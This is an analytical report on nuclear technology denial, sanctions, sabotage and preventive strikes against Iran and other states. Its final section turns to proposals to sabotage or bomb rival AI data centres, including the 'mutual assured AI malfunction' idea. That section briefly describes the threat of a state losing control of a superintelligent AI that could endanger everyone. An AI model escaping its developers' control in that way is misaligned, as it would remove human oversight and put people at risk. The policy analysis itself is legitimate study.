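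Iran bought its centrifuge technology on the black market. In 1987 it acquired drawings and sample parts from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to help Pakistan build its bomb. In the 1990s Iran bought parts for about 500 more machines.

Refusals by the main suppliers still seem to have delayed Iran considerably. Iran first enriched uranium at Natanz, its main enrichment site, in 2006, 19 years after its first purchase from Khan. It relied on an old and unreliable centrifuge, partly because export controls made it hard to get the carbon fibre and special steel that better models need. The war with Iraq also slowed the work, so denial doesn't explain the whole delay.

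In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had been working on a weapon and stopped in late 2003, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, repeatedly denied that the country was building a bomb, as CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) records. Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and in 2005 it offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and expand later. The Europeans turned this down, and Washington opposed any enrichment. In the 2015 nuclear deal, the Europeans and Washington accepted 5,060 centrifuges.

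### Sanctions, sabotage and threats

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, ordering it to stop enriching uranium and, from December 2006, banning sales of nuclear goods to it. In 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Iran's oil trade, and by 2013 its oil exports had fallen by more than half. Over roughly the same period, Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges, to about 19,000.

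Around 2009 and 2010, malware called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges it had there. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium grew by about 80 percent between late 2009 and late 2010.

The malware may have done more to postpone an Israeli attack than to slow enrichment. American officials later told The New York Times that the US government had pursued the operation partly to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran, and Israel did not attack in those years.

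Assassins also killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of the earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killings. Outsiders can't tell how much expertise the country lost, but within days of Fakhrizadeh's death Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections.

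Israel's open threats may have worked better. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran must not be allowed to accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting part of it into a form that is harder to enrich further, but the rest of its programme kept growing.

### The deal of 2015

Two things changed in 2013. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani as president, after he had promised to get sanctions lifted, and the Obama administration accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it agreed to:

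- use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, to enrich uranium for ten years, and remove about two-thirds of those it had installed
- enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power stations, for 15 years
- hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years
- stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years
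- disable the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium
- let the IAEA monitor its production of centrifuge parts and visit undeclared sites.

The US government measured the deal's effect by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It estimated two to three months before the deal and about a year after it. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, and the entire stock the deal allowed contained about 7.4 kilograms. Iran would have had to enrich much more uranium for one weapon, in plants monitored by inspectors and cameras, and then would have needed more time to build it.

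The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors verified Iran's commitments from January 2016 until 8 May 2019. That month, a year after President Trump left the deal, Iran had about 174 kilograms of enriched uranium, still under the deal's limit.

### After the United States left

Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions under a policy he called "maximum pressure". *How to Fight an Economic War* separates measures that deny a rival the means to grow stronger from measures that coerce it into changing its policy, and counts maximum pressure as coercion. The policy aimed to make Iran curb its nuclear programme and its support for armed groups abroad. Unlike denial, coercion works only if the target gives in.

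Iran waited a year, then abandoned its commitments in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment level and uranium stockpile. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and stopped applying the deal altogether that February. In April, days after an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent. In June 2022 it removed the extra cameras the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct what happened to the centrifuges Iran made during the resulting gap in monitoring.

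By the time Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, it had done nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and natural uranium contains about 139 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, at 20 percent there are four, and at 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235.

The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges and 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the deal's limit. The stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. In May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

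### The attack of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by failing to account for nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran told the agency the same day that it would open a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran reported 1,060 deaths and Israel reported 33.

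American intelligence agencies judged that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. But Israel concluded that Iran meant to rush to build one because its allied militias across the region were collapsing, according to Just Security's *Why War Why Now*. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told senators on 17 June that the lack of an order mattered little because Iran had enriched so much uranium. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field.

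Ratcliffe's argument, like much of the American case for the chip controls, is about capability. By the definitions used here, the attack was preventive, since neither Israel nor the United States showed that Iran was about to attack. The timing of the attack fits Bas and Coe's model, in which a state attacks when a rival's programme seems close to success. Iran was also unusually weak. During 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its main ally, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which made a war look less risky than it had for years.

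The IAEA judged from satellite images that bombs had directly hit the underground halls at Natanz and destroyed a pilot plant above ground. It expected very heavy damage at Fordow. Bombs also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and the facility at Isfahan where Iran could turn uranium into the metal needed for a bomb.

Estimates of the delay varied widely. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that a first American assessment put it at "a few months", which the White House called "flat-out wrong". According to Middle East Eye (2026), American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the attack and in nine months to a year after it. By these estimates, the attack added three to nine months. The figures describe how long a determined effort would take, not whether Iran would try to build a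 bomb or when it would have one.

### The missing uranium

Because of the strikes, outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear activities. On the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another critical resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage.

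Much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Reuters reported in February 2026, in a story carried by ThePrint, that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the material was intact. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes satellite images of regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or strengthening the site, and nobody outside Iran could check.

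Before June 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to within a few kilograms. After the attack Iran probably had less capacity to enrich, but other governments could no longer rule out a secret effort. Israel's raid on Osirak had led to a similar loss of knowledge about Iraq. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this kind of uncertainty makes preventive war more likely.

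### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the head of the IAEA present to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time killing Khamenei and other leaders. A small share of the targets were nuclear sites. The IAEA recorded damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a hit on a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

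American officials gave several reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles, its killing of protesters and the hope that Iranians would overthrow their government. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American bases. By that argument, the United States would have been pre-empting only Iran's retaliation for a preventive attack by an American ally. The war had a nuclear motive, but it was also meant to remove a hostile government.

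Iran fired missiles and drones at targets in Israel and the Gulf states, including some data centres, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *How to Fight an Economic War* argues that American officials had underestimated how easily Iran could do this, since a few attacks on ships were enough to frighten the rest away. By November 2026 the Pentagon put the cost of the war to the United States at $48.3 billion, and thousands of people had died. Like the planners of the Iraq war in 2003, the American government seems to have expected a much cheaper war.

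In May 2026, after two months of war, American agencies still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. The estimate is uncertain because nobody had found the uranium, but it suggests that a much larger war delayed an Iranian bomb little more than the 12 days of strikes in 2025 had.

Force did lead to a partial agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported in June that the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. The two sides had 60 days to settle the remaining issues and failed. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026) attributes the failure to different readings of the text. Fighting had already resumed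 in July, after Iranian attacks on ships.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran insisted on a right to enrich, while Trump had demanded "zero uranium enrichment". RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, told Pakistan's army chief in October that not "even a particle" of the enriched uranium would leave Iran, and that he has repeated this since. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

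The IAEA had not returned to any of the bombed plants. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, which still works. In a joint statement in September, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States had warned that the agency had "lost all visibility" of the highly enriched uranium. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the fourth enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

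Iran may now want a bomb more than it did before. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that the new supreme leader was seeking a warhead for a long-range missile. His father, the supreme leader killed in February, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The report is weak evidence because it is an anonymous wartime account, and American intelligence agencies were badly wrong about Iraq in 2002. It does fit the Iraqi precedent, since Saddam pursued a bomb more actively after Israel destroyed his reactor in 1981.

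Another attack would also be harder. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) describes a buried site that has led the Pentagon to rush tests of bombs that might reach deeper than those it dropped in 2025.

### One ladder or separate decisions

The table lists the main steps alongside the size of the programme. Figures up to 2019 are rounded, and all weights are for uranium alone.

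| Date | What governments were doing | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | First UN sanctions | About 330 | Under 5% | Almost none |
| Late 2009 | Sanctions, Stuxnet | About 8,700 | Under 5% | 1,200 kg |
| Late 2013 | Oil sanctions, first interim deal | About 19,000 | 20% | 4,800 kg |
| May 2019 | US out of the 2015 deal, Iran still within its limits | About 6,100 | 3.67% | 174 kg |
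| June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes | Over 20,000 | 60% | 9,875 kg |
| Late 2026 | War and blockade | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The years up to 2013 look most like step-by-step escalation. Iran got centrifuges despite refusals to sell and installed them despite UN sanctions, and governments added sabotage and oil sanctions as the number of centrifuges rose. Even then, Washington and Israel had different aims, since the Americans used sabotage partly to hold the Israelis back.

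Events stopped following the sequence in 2013, when the United States, after years of harsher measures, moved to a milder one and accepted some enrichment. The only row of the table in which the programme shrank comes after that choice. Trump then gave up the deal while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran complied with it, so a failure of the deal can't explain his decision. Israel attacked in 2025 two days before planned talks, and the United States and Israel attacked in 2026 two days after a round of talks had ended. UN sanctions returned after the first strikes and the American naval blockade came during the second war, so economic pressure followed force as well as preceding it.

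Different governments also made these decisions, without a shared plan. Obama thought a limited programme under inspection was safe enough. Netanyahu opposed the deal from the start and had prepared for an attack for more than a decade. Before taking office, Trump had promised to leave the deal.

The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal led Iran to drop the deal's limits and enrich uranium to 60 percent, which became the main argument for attacking it. The loss of inspections after the 2025 attack then made Iran look more dangerous in 2026. A government that abandons a measure that works can lead the next government to see no alternative to force, even if nobody planned it.

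### Did denial fail, or did the deal work?

People who think denial failed can point to every row of the table except the one for May 2019. Despite sanctions, export controls and sabotage, Iran went from about 330 centrifuges to about 19,000 in seven years. It also mastered the technology, which no foreign supplier could then take back.

However, Iran might have moved faster without export controls. It told inspectors that it planned more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but it never installed half that number. It also had no bomb 38 years after its first purchase from Khan, although its leaders' caution probably explains part of that. The controls seem to have slowed the programme a good deal, but they never limited how far it could go.

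The deal set a ceiling, which Iran respected while the United States took part and for a year afterwards. It cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium by more than 95 percent and lengthened breakout time by nine or ten months. That is at least as long as the delay from the 2025 strikes, although the measures differ, because breakout time covers only the uranium and the later estimates cover a whole weapon. The IAEA put the yearly cost of monitoring Iran under the deal at about €10 million. The larger drawback was sanctions relief, which critics feared would pay for missiles and for Iran's allied militias. On that view, the deal slowed Iran's nuclear progress but helped it gain power in other ways.

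A better objection is that the deal's limits were temporary. The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the caps on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level in 2031. Obama said in 2015 that by the deal's last years breakout time might shrink "almost down to zero". In the bargaining model, such a deal only delays the power shift. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive from Tehran showing that Iran had kept its old weapons research, and the IAEA later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran may have been keeping the option of a bomb for later.

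These objections are about what would have happened in the 2030s, and they do little to show that the deal was failing in 2018. If the deal had survived, Iran would have entered 2026 with at most 203 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and inspectors in its plants. Instead, it had about ten bombs' worth of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which nobody outside the country could find. The evidence suggests that the deal was working when Trump abandoned it, though it does not show whether the deal would have led to a longer agreement or to the same crisis several years later.

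The commitment problem usually concerns whether a rising state will keep its promises. In Iran's case, promises from the United States, the stronger side, were just as hard to rely on, because one American president could undo what another had agreed. Iran's negotiators now ask Washington to lift the blockade, waive sanctions and release frozen money before talks start. Their foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, explained why in early December 2026, saying, "There is no trust."

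## States that were denied technology and never attacked

Governments have withheld nuclear help from many states that nobody attacked. Some of those states built a bomb anyway, and others gave up. Iraq and Iran are the best-known cases of technology denial because other countries later bombed them, but judging by those two cases alone would wrongly suggest that denial usually ends in an attack.

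### China

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, and the Soviet Union agreed to help. The agreement began to break down in June 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to trace what followed. When Soviet help ended, China had received neither the key parts for a plutonium complex nor the sample bomb that Moscow had promised. Chinese engineers continued alone, and by January 1964 their plant at Lanzhou was producing highly enriched uranium.

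President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In 1963 his military chiefs listed ways to coerce it, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. Officials also discussed flying in several hundred commandos from Taiwan. In December the chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed a great many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

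Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack in April 1964. He thought it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had already concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China without China being able to strike back at American territory.

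On 15 September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They remained open to joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest when they approached him ten days later. Burr and Richelson think his response effectively settled the matter. Johnson was also weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate.

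American intelligence was worse than the planners knew. Analysts assumed China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In August 1964 they judged that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. It tested one on 16 October, made with uranium from Lanzhou, which a raid on Baotou alone would not have affected.

After China's first nuclear test, the Johnson administration worked with its allies on trade controls to keep advanced goods out of China's nuclear programme. These controls replaced force only after the United States had accepted a nuclear-armed China. During border fighting with China in 1969, the Soviet Union threatened the programme it had once helped but, like the United States, did not attack it.

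### Pakistan

Pakistan decided to build a nuclear bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States concentrated on stopping France from selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, while A.Q. Khan's network bought centrifuge parts across Europe. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes how British customs officers noticed the purchases only in 1978. Britain acted too late to keep Pakistan from getting the electrical inverters that drive centrifuges, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to make their own.

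The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, but its allies showed little interest in being as strict. The State Department's *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* record one official saying that the main problem was controlling the foreign-owned subsidiaries of supplier companies. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan F-16 fighters and billions of dollars in aid. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* shows that officials kept trying to block sensitive exports, though they thought this could delay the nuclear programme but not stop it.

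India had more reason than the United States to fear a Pakistani bomb, but its intelligence services did not discover the centrifuge effort until April 1979. *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning* (Joshi 2022) attributes this partly to faith in technology denial. In 1975 and 1976 India's Joint Intelligence Committee reported that Pakistan was struggling to buy plutonium technology under tightening international rules. India's own scientists had found enrichment very hard, so the committee did not expect Pakistan to manage it. Joshi argues that an attack would have been more practical in the 1970s, when India's conventional forces were far superior. India's experience is close to the danger in Bas and Coe's model, where delaying a programme makes the observer complacent.

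India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike and then called it off at the last minute. According to a book summarised in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, India shelved one plan in late 1983 after the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission warned an Indian counterpart that Pakistan would retaliate by bombing India's research centre at Trombay, near Mumbai. American analysts had earlier listed other likely deterrents, including Kahuta's defences, severe foreign criticism and the chance that China would intervene.

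The United States had led the effort to deny Pakistan the technology, but it also helped protect the country from attack. In September 1984 its ambassador told President Zia ul-Haq that Washington would notify him at once of any sign of an Indian attack, according to Pakistan Today's *India, Israel almost attacked Kahuta*.

Accounts differ on how close India came to attacking Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, told Business Today (2025) that a joint plan with Israel "was just talk". Much of the detail comes from journalists and retired officials, but Washington took the possibility seriously. A presidential directive held by the Reagan Library ordered U.S. officials to plan for a possible Indian strike. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

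### North Korea

Foreign suppliers had little to withhold from North Korea. In the 1980s it built its main reactor at Yongbyon from a publicly available British design for a gas-graphite reactor, the type that France had refused to sell Iraq. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the next year it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began removing fuel from the reactor that contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

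The Pentagon prepared a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". His staff were confident they could destroy the reactor, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a full war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days.

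Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze lasted until the end of 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

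The deal ended the crisis, but Washington wanted one so badly because it feared retaliation. The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than the four or five years of delay that Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. But it covered only plutonium, and North Korea was meanwhile acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Libya

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. It ordered a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and American support for South Korea's nuclear power stations, and South Korea cancelled the order in January 1976.

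Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 test. The United States pressed it to give up plutonium work in the 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected and revealed that the work was continuing, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Taiwan depended on American protection and could not easily replace it. Pakistan also depended on American aid, but the United States had less leverage there in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

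Libya was an enemy of the United States, so it had no alliance to lose. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces Libya's centrifuge technology, like North Korea's, to Pakistan. In October 2003 American and British officials intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would abandon Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

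Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion, which had begun nine months earlier. But Libya had been under sanctions for years over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie and had started secret talks before 2003. It also had less to give up than Iran or Pakistan, since its engineers had never got an enrichment plant working. In 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, for reasons unconnected with the abandoned programme. North Korea's government took his overthrow as proof that disarming had been a mistake.

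### When governments attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested whether a history of violent conflict, the proliferator's type of government and other factors made this more likely. Violent conflict had a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, for a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Past fighting very probably raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Another team reran the analysis from the original data and code and got the same figures, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

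Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not deter attackers. This seems to contradict the Indian and Korean cases, perhaps partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include attacks that governments only considered. Governments may consider bombing the programmes they find threatening, then choose which to bomb based on how damaging they expect a war to be. Fuhrmann's separate survey supports this, since he lists the damage a war would cause among the reasons the United States did not attack China and North Korea.

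All the non-nuclear states in that survey whose nuclear sites were attacked were undemocratic. This may reflect attackers' distrust of dictators, but most of the democracies that sought a bomb were also American allies, so it is hard to tell whether they were spared because of their form of government or their alliance.

Whether bombing delays a nuclear programme is a separate question, and the results of the attacks that Fuhrmann describes vary widely. Allied bombing of a heavy-water plant in Norway in 1943 set production back by a few months. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria bulldozed the ruins. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, count attacks that a state makes to delay a rival's bomb. That definition matters for Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s, which was part of a campaign against economic targets.

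Syria was unusually easy to stop because its programme depended on one site. President George W. Bush thought bombing the reactor would be simple, but he declined to do it because he feared "severe blowback" from attacking without warning or justification. Few governments condemned Israel when it later bombed the reactor.

### Threats that leave no trace

Comparing states that were sanctioned with states that were not can make sanctions look useless even when they work, because the states they deterred are counted among the unsanctioned. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have mostly failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries importing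 enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology. After that, the states that would have suffered most from sanctions had reason not to start a programme.

Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions stops 16 of them. The other four go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find that they failed in all four cases, and would miss the 16 in which the threat worked.

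Miller's best evidence is that fewer states sought nuclear weapons after the threat of sanctions became credible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American alliances and the end of the Cold War could also have contributed, and some states may have lost interest without any threat. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in an ISSF roundtable, found the case for sanctions convincing from the mid-1970s onwards. Pakistan fits Miller's argument, because it started in 1972 and was already committed when Congress acted. South Korea reversed course because of threats, before the United States imposed anything.

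Miller also finds, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Foreign governments watch these states more closely, and the states have more to lose if their supplies are cut off. This supports the case for keeping a buyer dependent, an argument some American officials also made for selling chips to China.

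### When the know-how is domestic

Denial gets harder as more countries can make what suppliers refuse to sell. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this has already happened with the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that nearly any state could now build such machines without foreign help or export-controlled materials. MIT News reports that he also found existing policies would not have stopped past programmes.

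*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reprints Kemp's comparison of a centrifuge plant with the first American enrichment plant. The American plant, at Oak Ridge, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. Because such a plant is easy to hide, Kemp thinks governments may need to concentrate on why states want weapons.

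Kemp shows that export controls no longer keep centrifuges out of reach, but a state still needs skilled engineers who can run thousands of machines together, and many governments cannot organise that. Libya is the best example. It had money, imported parts and help from Khan's network, and its centrifuge programme still failed. Iran needed 19 years to get its main plant working.

Kemp's argument applies less well to advanced chips for now. A state can enrich uranium for a bomb with old machines, but making leading chips requires newer equipment every few years. If China learned to build that equipment itself, export controls would lose most of their effect, as they did in Pakistan once engineers there could copy inverters.

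### How often failed denial led to force

One way to estimate the risk is to list the states that kept working on a bomb, or on a reactor that could supply one, after foreign governments refused to help them. The table leaves out attacks during wars that had already begun for other reasons.

| State | Technology or help withheld | Who considered or used force | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet help from 1959 | United States, Soviet Union | No |
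| Israel | Official French help from 1960 | Egypt | No |
| India | Nuclear supplies after its 1974 test | Pakistan | No |
| Pakistan | Plutonium plant, centrifuge parts | India | No |
| South Africa | American reactor fuel | Soviet Union | No |
| North Korea | Most Western technology | United States, South Korea | No |
| Iraq | Gas-graphite reactor | Israel, United States | Yes, 1981 and 2003 |
| Syria | Research reactor | Israel, United States | Yes, 2007 |
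| Iran | Centrifuge plant, reactor fuel | Israel, United States | Yes, 2025 and 2026 |

Three of the nine states where denial failed were attacked, although at least one government seriously considered using force against each of the nine. The United States also refused to share its nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union, Britain and France after 1945, and all three built bombs without being attacked. Including them lowers the rate to three in twelve. Adding South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, which gave up their weapons programs, lowers it to three in fifteen.

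Even that may be too high a share of all attempts at denial, since Miller's deterred states appear on no such list. American intelligence estimates provide a partial check because they were made before the outcomes were known. In December 1975 analysts estimated how soon various countries could have a nuclear device. The National Security Archive names eight: Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Two of the eight built bombs, and only Iran was later attacked to stop it from doing so. The list measured technical ability more than intention, and it missed Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria.

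With nine cases, the estimate of a third has a 95 percent range of roughly 7 to 70 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases are not independent. Israel attacked all three of the bombed states, and each had been its enemy for decades. Outside the Middle East, the table lists five failures of denial and no attacks. The share could therefore reflect Israel's situation more than the effect of denial.

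The table also can't show that failed denial caused an attack. Suppliers withdrew from Iran in 1979, and the strikes came 46 years later, after a deal had worked for several years and then collapsed. Governments tend to deny technology to states that they or their allies might fight, so there would be some correlation between denial and force even if neither affected the other.

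## Proposals to sabotage or strike rival AI data centres

No government has openly attacked another country's AI programme to stop it, but a few writers have discussed the idea. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted to enforce a worldwide ban on training very powerful AI, which he expects to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Two later works concern rivalry between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals will sabotage any country's bid for dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the US government work out when it might intervene against China.

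### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They want great powers to deter one another from racing towards it, and they want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also want the United States to build up its economic and military strength.

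*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the leading state keeps control of its AI, it might overpower the others as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. If it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone.

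A state that fears being overpowered by a rival's AI faces a commitment problem, like those that lead to preventive war. The fear of an accident is different, because a rival that kept a sincere promise of restraint might still lose control of its AI. To reassure others, the rival would have to show that its work was safe as well as peaceful in purpose. Sabotage motivated by either fear would be preventive, although writers on the subject often call it preemptive.

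Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM is already the default, because an advanced AI project depends on large data centres that rivals can find and disrupt, so they do not ask governments to create it. In one version of their summary, threatened states "may threaten to sabotage" a rival's project, while in the forum version, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they "may preventively sabotage" it. A government whose threat works never has to act on it, whereas preventive sabotage is an attack. Both versions also describe the world as "already approaching" a balance like mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. This is a weaker claim than that the balance already exists.

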